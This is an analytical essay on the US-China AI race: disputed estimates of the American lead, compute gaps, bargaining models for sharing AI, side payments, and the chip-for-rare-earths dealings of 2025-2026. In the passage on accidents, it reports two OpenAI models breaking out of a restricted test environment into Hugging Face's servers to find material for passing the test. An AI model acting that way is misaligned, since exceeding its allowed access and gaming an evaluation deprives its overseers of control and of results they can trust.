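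Chinese companies seem to be acting more on ambition than on fear of catastrophe. According to a post by jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AI to match people but have thought less about AI that far surpasses them. If so, they may see self-improvement mainly as a way to catch up.

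Warnings from the state that is behind are also weak evidence of real concern, because that state benefits if the leader becomes frightened enough to slow down or share. A pause by a Chinese developer would be more persuasive than an article in *Qiushi*. Likewise, Smith argues that China needs to be "properly scared", but China could easily see an American attempt to frighten it as a trick to stop it from catching up.

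Both governments have responded to warnings about AI by suspecting the motives behind them. Trump said that people who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying "to stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". Thorbecke reports that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes both leaders as apparently uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps even hostile to it. The fear of falling behind thus makes each government less likely to believe in a danger that might otherwise persuade it to cooperate.

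An accident is harder to dismiss than a rival's warning. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. Zhong saw it as a serious sign that people could lose control of AI, but also blamed it on an American approach that leaves too much to the market. An accident in one country can therefore convince the other that the danger is real without persuading it to change its own plans.

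## Uncertainty about the size of the lead

In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Two weeks later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Both claims may have been sincere, because the size of the lead depends on what one measures. A government that doesn't know how far ahead it is can't tell how much of its lead it would give up by sharing.

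### Estimates of the lead

The most common measure of the lead is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates this from an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla that covers only open-weight models.

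Other estimates compare test scores directly. Business Today (2026) reports one from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a series from Bloomberg Intelligence. Qi's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?", 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Source of the estimate | Date | American lead |
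|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent, down from 9 in May |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 18 points (65 to 47) |

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. They also report that the capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grew that fast, it would reach the present American level in about two years. The gap between individual companies can be even larger. According to Epoch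 AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Its chips are equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s and use 170 megawatts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, estimates that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The share is higher when measured by electrical power, at about 18 per cent, because Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity.

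Forecasts of the lead also depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in the supply of memory for AI chips to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Together, these forecasts imply that Nvidia's lead in the total computing power it produces would fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

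### Why the estimates disagree

A small gap between two models' scores can mean a large difference in how often they make mistakes. If one model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and another answers 94 per cent, the second makes twice as many mistakes, though their scores are only 3 points apart.

A lead measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, which it equated to four months. If progress became twice as fast, the same 8 points would represent two months.

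New releases can quickly change estimates of the lead. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought K3 could cut the gap to weeks. A country tends to look strongest just after one of its companies releases a model and weakest just before the next release.

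Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In a CAISI test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private tests than its developer's report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Private tests are probably the better guide because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, although CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead.

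The choice of tests may have greatly changed one Chinese model's standing in a few weeks. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By early December its score had fallen to 47 and its rank from fourth to twelfth. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile added harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions. American companies had also released stronger models, which explains some of the fall in rank but not the lower score. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed.

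### Unreleased models and copied methods

Comparisons of public models leave out those that companies have not released. RANE (2026) noted in July that the rankings placing K3 third excluded Anthropic's unreleased Mythos. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, Tang Jie, says the gap may be widening because American companies hold back so many models. But Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief that China has non-public models too, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If the public gap is four months, and the best unreleased models are five months ahead of the public ones in the United States and one month ahead in China, the real gap is eight months.

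Chip counts are also incomplete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

Even an accurate figure for today's gap wouldn't show how fast China could progress alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China develops itself from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models in research. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps pace with the United States, but owes a third of its progress to American sources. If it lost access to those sources, it would be ten months behind after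 a year. Its threat to race would then be weaker than its models' test scores suggest, and it would have more reason to accept a deal. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American developers also build products on Chinese open models, so some American progress depends on China.

### How mistaken beliefs affect a deal

In Stafford and Trager's example of a bargain over shared discoveries, the leader and the laggard both accept only if the gap is 2. If the true gap is 2 but the leader believes it is 3 and the laggard believes it is 1, each overestimates its own position and refuses a deal that would benefit both. The opposite mistakes would not prevent the deal, since a leader that believes the gap is 1 will share and a laggard that believes it is 3 will accept.

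Current estimates of the lead fall on both sides of a gap of 2 discoveries. If a discovery takes two and a half months on average, as in the earlier illustration with monthly periods, Mozilla's estimate of four months is a gap of 1.6 discoveries, and CAISI's estimate of eight months is a gap of 3.2.

Neither state has to be certain of the gap, though. On the payoffs given earlier, a leader that thinks the gap is either 2 or 3 should share if it puts the chance that it is 2 above roughly 40 per cent. A laggard that thinks the gap is either 1 or 2 should accept if it puts the chance that it is 1 below about 36 per cent.

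Uncertainty can even make a deal possible. Suppose both states think gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. Withholding and racing is worth 25.7 on average to the leader, less than the 26.8 it gets by sharing. Racing is worth −3.7 on average to the laggard, less than the −2.4 it gets from the deal. Both therefore accept. If they knew the gap, they would agree in only one of the three cases.

This no longer works if only the leader knows the gap, because its offer gives the laggard information. A leader that knew the gap was 3 wouldn't offer to share, so the laggard can infer that the gap is 1 or 2. Racing is now worth −1.5 on average to the laggard, which is better than −2.4, so it refuses. The United States probably knows more about the gap than China does, because American officials can ask their own companies about unreleased models, and anyone can download many of China's best models.

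An offer can also reveal part of what is for sale. To sell a training method, the leader has to say roughly what it does, and the laggard's engineers may learn from this where to look. In the invented transfer, worth 3 to the leader and 8 to the laggard, suppose the description alone is worth 2 to the laggard. For a leader with a k of 0.4 in Grieco's formula, a completed deal is worth 1 and a declined offer is worth −0.8. The leader should make the offer only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above about 44 per cent.

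The laggard can't tell what the leader has held back. If Washington had offered China its best model in July, Beijing could not have checked whether American companies had a better one. If the laggard thinks there is an even chance that the leader is hiding a newer model, which would cut the offered model's value from 8 to 4, it expects a gain of 6 and will pay less. Even an honest leader therefore gets less money, because it can't easily prove that it has nothing better.

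### A model of what states know in a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, examine whether states take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, each state's performance p is its capability x minus the safety level s that it chooses. There are two states, and each one's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The first state's chance of winning is

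P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m(p₁ − p₂)</sup>)

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably the better performer wins. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. In the older model the better performer always wins, as if m were infinite.

The payoffs are the same as in the older model, with enmity written as η, so the first state can expect

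s₁P + (1 − η)s₂(1 − P)

By reducing its safety, a state becomes more likely to win but also more likely to win nothing of value.

The paper compares three cases. In the "unknown" case, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same safety level. In the "private" case, each knows only its own, and more capable states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. In the "public" case, both capabilities are known to both states, and safety depends on the distance between them. If m is infinite and η is 0.9, the model's rules give these average risks of disaster:

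| What each state knows | Capabilities between 0 and 1 | Capabilities between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability (unknown) | 44% | 0% |
| Its own capability (private) | 65% | 30% |
| Both capabilities (public) | 63% | 38% |

The safest case is when states know least about who is ahead. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting back on safety would help it, and it knows its rival is unsure too.

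When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, but closely matched states cut safety to get ahead. When capabilities are private, disasters come mainly from races between two weak states, because even the winner has skimped on safety. As the range of capabilities widens, pairs of weak states become rare faster than pairs of closely matched states, which is why public knowledge is more dangerous in the last column.

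Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge also depends on how decisive the race is, which m measures. Two states that know they are exactly equal each choose a safety level of 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, that is 0.11 if m is 20, 0.37 if m is 6, and 1 if m is below about 2.2. Close rivals therefore become much more careful when luck plays a larger part. States with private knowledge adjust less, because they don't know whether their rival is close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when it is below.

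It is hard to judge which side of that line AI is on. According to the paper, m should be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one and progress is predictable. Training larger models with more chips fits that description fairly well. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones while using about a seventh of the computing power, so resources alone don't decide who is ahead.

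The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters just as much, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When capabilities are unknown and lie between 0 and 1, changing this assumption raises the risk of disaster from 44 to 69 per cent. The changed model seems closer to AI, where the loser's system could also escape control.

States in the model choose their safety level only once, and they can't share technology or decide what to reveal. But an offer to share would move them from private towards public knowledge. That should reduce the danger in a race where the leader is far ahead, but could increase it in a close, decisive one.

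### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as an example of a race driven by a mistaken belief. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

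Fear of being behind helps explain why the United States started building missiles so quickly, but not why it continued. It had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Better information about China's AI models might likewise do little to slow American companies that have other reasons to hurry.

### Whether better measurement would make sharing easier

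A trusted measure of the gap would help most if each government overestimates its own position, as Trump and China Daily may have done. If a joint test showed that the gap in Stafford and Trager's example was 2, a leader that had believed 3 and a laggard that had believed 1 would both change their minds. But if both were simply unsure, the same test would prevent a deal whenever the gap turned out to be 1 or 3.

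Publishing the results could also increase opposition to sharing. In Yeung and Quek's survey, Americans were less supportive of a trade deal when they read that China would gain more, and a public index would give them similar news after every transfer. If a Chinese model's score rose from 47 to 55, critics would probably attribute the whole rise to American help, even if Chinese engineers were responsible for most of it.

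The two governments could keep the results to themselves and measure only what the deal requires, such as whether each transfer arrived and worked as promised. But they would still have to agree on the size of the initial gap. Even with public models and many benchmarks, Bogaart and colleagues report only a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

States that want a deal would have some reason to take part honestly. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader has to persuade the laggard that the gap is at least 2, and the laggard has to persuade the leader that it is at most 2, so each would want to enter its best model. But the leader would have to expose an unreleased model, and it might learn that the laggard is almost level. The laggard would then refuse the bargain, and if the race was decisive, both would know that whichever cut safety further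 could win.

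## Side payments and linked issues

A side payment is something given in return for the thing shared to make a deal acceptable, such as money, minerals, a promise or a concession in another dispute. In the hypothetical transfer, the laggard gains 8 units and the leader only 3, so the laggard could offer the leader a side payment to accept.

Suppose k, the leader's sensitivity to the gap in gains, is 1. Under Grieco's formula, the leader values the transfer at 3 − 5 = −2 and refuses. If the laggard pays s units, the leader's gain rises to 3 + s and the laggard's falls to 8 − s, so the gap shrinks by twice the payment. To the leader, the deal is now worth

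(3 + s) − (5 − 2s) = 3s − 2

The leader should therefore accept any payment above two-thirds of a unit, about 8 per cent of the laggard's gain. A leader that cared more about the gap would ask for more, but never more than 2.5 units, because a payment of that size closes the gap by leaving each state with a gain of 5.5.

### Why so cheap a deal can fail

This arithmetic treats a unit of payment as interchangeable with a unit of AI. If China paid in soybeans, Americans would be better off, but the soybeans would do little to offset what the Chinese armed forces gained from a better model. If the payment adds to the leader's own gain without narrowing the gap that worries it, the deal is worth 3 + s − 5k to the leader. At a k of 1, the minimum payment the leader would accept rises from two-thirds of a unit to 2 units. At a k of 2 it is 7, nearly everything the laggard gains, and above a k of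 2.2 it exceeds that gain.

The two governments also lack a common measure of value. Training methods and inspection rights, unlike metals, have no market price, and each side has reason to exaggerate what its concessions are worth.

The laggard may never pay, since it gains nothing more by paying once it holds the weights. If the leader puts the chance of payment at one in five, it needs a promise of 3.3 units, and a bigger promise is more tempting to break. If the laggard pays in advance, the leader could take the money and hand over an inferior model. Monthly payments for access to a model on the leader's computers would limit either side's loss to about a month's payment or access.

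Future gains are probably the hardest to price. A leader with a k of 1 that expects the laggard's gain to compound to 27, as in the earlier example, will want a payment of 7 units. A laggard with the same k that expects its gain to stay at 8 will pay at most 4.3. Even if both forecasts are sincere, no payment would satisfy both states.

With a royalty, the two states would not have to agree on a forecast of the laggard's gain. If the laggard handed over a third of whatever it gained, a leader with a k of 1 would accept however large the gain became. But somebody would have to work out, from accounts kept by China, how much of China's growth came from an American model.

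Washington's charges on chip sales resemble a royalty, but they came out of American chipmakers' revenue, at 15 and later 25 per cent. Unless the chipmakers raised their prices, the money moved from their shareholders to the Treasury and China paid nothing extra. The charge also does not rise if a Chinese company does something remarkable with the chips. In August 2025 the AI newsletter Transformer warned that Trump might keep giving up a long-term American advantage for "wads of cash today".

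### Linking one issue to another

Governments often compensate each other with concessions on a different issue, because giving cash to a rival is hard to defend at home. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979) that linking issues can help both sides, by combining a deal that benefits one side more with a deal that benefits the other more. Many people already saw linkage as a way for a strong state to use its power on one issue to get its way on another.

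Suppose China offers the United States a secure supply of minerals that is worth 8 to the United States and 3 to China. If k is 1 for both, the United States rejects the AI transfer and China rejects the mineral deal, because each values the deal it rejects at −2. If they combine the two deals, each gains 11 and neither falls behind.

James Sebenius, who had worked on the American delegation to the law of the sea talks, examined both the benefits and the risks of adding issues to a negotiation in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983). Adding an issue can make agreement possible when each side cares most about a different part of the package, but it can also destroy a deal that was within reach. If the two sides have independent chances of 80 per cent of settling the AI transfer and 60 per cent of settling minerals, a package that needs both has only a 48 per cent chance. A new issue also brings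 in new ministries and companies with the power to object.

Grieco thought a state that expected to gain more from a deal could help to close the gap by offering its partner side payments, which institutions could help to arrange. His theory therefore predicts that the state gaining less will want compensation it considers adequate, not that every unequal deal will fail. Russia's promise to limit missile exports, made alongside the space-station agreement of 1993, was strategic compensation, which may be why it satisfied Washington better than money would have.

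### Paying a laggard to stay out of the race

A leader might also want to pay the laggard to stop its own research. Stafford and Trager compare such payments with their bargain, in which the leader shares older discoveries instead.

A single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader can stop if the laggard cheats, but the gap widens while the laggard does no research and receives only money. Suppose the laggard would give up racing without being paid once it was six discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. When the laggard is five behind, it can foresee that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to start racing at once, while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and will not pay at a gap of five. The same reasoning applies at four, three, and so on back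 to the start, so the two never reach a deal.

Shared knowledge avoids this because the gap stays constant, so the leader has as much reason to share next year as it has now.

The chain of reasoning fails if discoveries are rare, because the last payment is then far off. With a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period and a discount factor of 0.95, a stream of payments that ends at the next discovery is worth about as much as 2.3 payments made today. With a 2 per cent chance, it is worth about 14.5, which may be enough to keep the laggard out of the race. Stafford and Trager find some cases where only cash works. Sharing works where cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away. AI discoveries do come quickly today, but a government that expects transformative AI within a few years will doubt that the second condition holds.

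Letting the laggard use a model on the leader's computers is more like giving it cash than sharing knowledge. The laggard gets the model's answers but, apart from what it can learn by training on them, does not learn how to build a model, so it falls further behind as a developer. This makes a deal harder to design, because a worried leader would offer access before other kinds of sharing.

### Nuclear help in return for restraint

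Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can get help with civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the transfer of weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between five nuclear powers and everyone else. The objectors included several states that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years.

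The United States and the Soviet Union began revising the draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Article III requires inspections to avoid hampering members' economic and technological development. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

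About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this in part to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the protection that nuclear powers offer their allies. Dane Swango, a historian they cite, denies that the treaty exchanged help for restraint, because the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential in persuading other states to accept the treaty, whatever the United States intended.

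A more serious objection is that civilian help can spread the ability to make weapons. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies which found that states receiving civilian help are more likely both to seek and to acquire nuclear weapons. One of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that states which had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but governments that don't want a bomb are probably more willing to sign, so the treaty may not explain all of the difference. After 1974 most of the main suppliers refused to help states that had not joined non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Gibbons found that this persuaded some states to join.

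The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for an AI bargain with China than for one with smaller countries. It exempted the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, including China, which tested one in 1964 and did not join the treaty until 1992. The states that accepted restraint were mostly much weaker than the superpowers, and many had a nuclear-armed protector. China today has no protector and is close behind the United States in AI, so it resembles the states that kept their weapons more than those that gave them up.

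### What China could offer for AI

China could compensate the United States by restraining its own AI development. If an American transfer shortened the US lead by three months, a verified three-month pause in Chinese frontier training would roughly restore it. Of all the possible side payments, a pause comes closest to being measurable in the same units as the transfer. It is also the one China would find hardest to accept, and cheating would be hard to detect.

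Inspection is valuable mainly because it makes other promises believable. If inspections raised the leader's estimate of the chance of payment from one in five to four in five, the promised payment it required would fall from 3.3 units to about 0.8. Inspectors would also learn a lot about Chinese data centres, which would benefit the United States and give China a reason to keep them out.

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and fighter aircraft, and China refines most of the world's supply. They matter more to American security than soybeans do. China can also deliver them month by month and stop if Washington cuts off access to AI, so neither side has to trust the other for long. Their value as payment will fall, though, as other countries open mines and refineries, whereas China would permanently keep any training method it received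 in exchange.

Access to the Chinese market is easier to measure. Chinese orders for American crops and aircraft would mainly help win votes in Congress, as the guaranteed American share of the work did for the FSX fighter.

### Chips and rare earths in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have already linked AI chips to minerals in their bargaining. China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. The resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters that resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China was part of a trade deal that also covered rare-earth magnets.

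In *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 ChinaFile discussion, China specialists debated who had won. One thought the cut-off had wrongly convinced Washington that Beijing had all the leverage, and that Trump had since made a series of concessions for little or nothing in return. Another thought Washington was reluctant to expand its chip controls because it feared losing the mineral licences.

This was an odd side payment because China offered supplies that it had sold without such licences until April. The United States was no better off than at the start of 2025, though much better off than if the shortages had continued. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the September talks over the video app TikTok similarly, saying that China had got "the promise of things that won't happen". A government that can impose a restriction and then trade its removal for concessions has a reason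 to impose more restrictions.

In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them, and in October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Trump also lowered tariffs, while China promised to buy soybeans and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

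A freeze of this kind may still favour one side. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US China tech freeze* (2025), McGuire thought the status quo helped China catch up more than it helped American technology. That would be true if China were replacing American chips faster than the United States was replacing Chinese minerals.

According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), when Trump allowed H200 sales in December, he said he had discussed them with Xi, but Chinese authorities were reportedly planning to limit purchases. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States was getting little in return for chips that China didn't want. These points are connected because a government will not offer much in return for something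 it is trying to do without.

By November 2026, China and the United States were extending their truce a couple of months at a time. China prolonged its pause on rare-earth export controls by two months, and the truce now expires on 10 January (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). A week later, Washington announced its new chip rules, which also require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen and agreed to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance. China has thus used its minerals to obtain delays and exceptions in American chip policy, but not an end to the controls.

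Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times larger American computing capacity would be in 2030 than all the computing power available to Chinese companies. It compares this ratio under strict enforcement of the controls and under a deal-making policy in which Chinese companies rent American computing power through American cloud companies.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
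|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

The United States loses most of its advantage by making deals if Chinese chipmakers struggle, but much less if they do well. Nobody yet knows how well they will do, so nobody can say how many tonnes of rare earths the concession is worth. Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle on neither policy, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

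### A threat in place of a payment

A leading state can also make a deal more attractive by making refusal worse for its rival. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten restrictions, which they call "throttling", to encourage a deal both sides can accept.

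IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out an argument that starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Some doubt that China would keep to a joint slowdown anyway. NIPP, an American security think tank, argued in July 2026 that China gains most by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

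In the earlier example of a deal that required the laggard to close its frontier programme, the laggard gained 2 and the leader 9. A laggard with a k of 1 values this deal at −5. In theory, a payment of about 1.7 from the leader would be enough for the laggard to accept, but regular payments might break down in the way Stafford and Trager describe. If the leader instead threatened restrictions that would reduce the laggard's payoff by 3 and its own by 1, refusing the deal would also be worth −5 to the laggard. A slightly harsher threat would therefore make the laggard prefer the deal.

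China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. If that raised the American loss to 3, the same as China's, refusing the deal would be worth only −3 to China, and it would turn the deal down. China would also have trouble trusting Washington to leave its own restrictions off once the Chinese programme had closed. An American leader with a k of 1 would count itself 1 unit better off after imposing them, because China would lose more than the United States would. For the same reason, China would believe the threat to impose them.

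### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Goldstein and Salib had earlier suggested a more generous bargain. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, so that neither would have to come second.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing power from sharing benefits, which leaves the balance between giver and recipient much as it was. New medicines, money and monitored access to an older model are benefits. Unmonitored access to the best model is power, and so is a real vote on how the United States uses its most advanced systems. The essay describes the line as blurred, because a large enough gift of money that the giver can't take back also makes the recipient stronger.

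A leader worried about its position will prefer to offer benefits because they don't change who is ahead. The laggard may find them inadequate for the same reason, especially if it must give up its own frontier programme in return. The essay doubts that China would do so for benefits alone, because the United States could later break its promise and keep sole control of the technology. Friedman makes a similar point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* about deals that rest on fear of disaster. Two governments can share that fear and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who gets access to frontier research.

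*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps. China could halt its programme without dismantling it, and restart if Washington broke its word. This would preserve the threat that Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on, although the threat would weaken each year as the idle programme's chips aged and its engineers left.

The essay also mentions escrow, in which each state deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it breaks the agreement. The deposit has to be worth more than the state could gain by cheating. That is feasible when states trade a year's access to a model for a year's supply of minerals. It is much less feasible when a state promises to share the benefits of superintelligence, because a state with such a system might be able to replace any deposit it lost. The essay concedes that the leading state might then break almost any commitment with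 little to lose, and that a lagging state that expected this might refuse a deal it would otherwise want.
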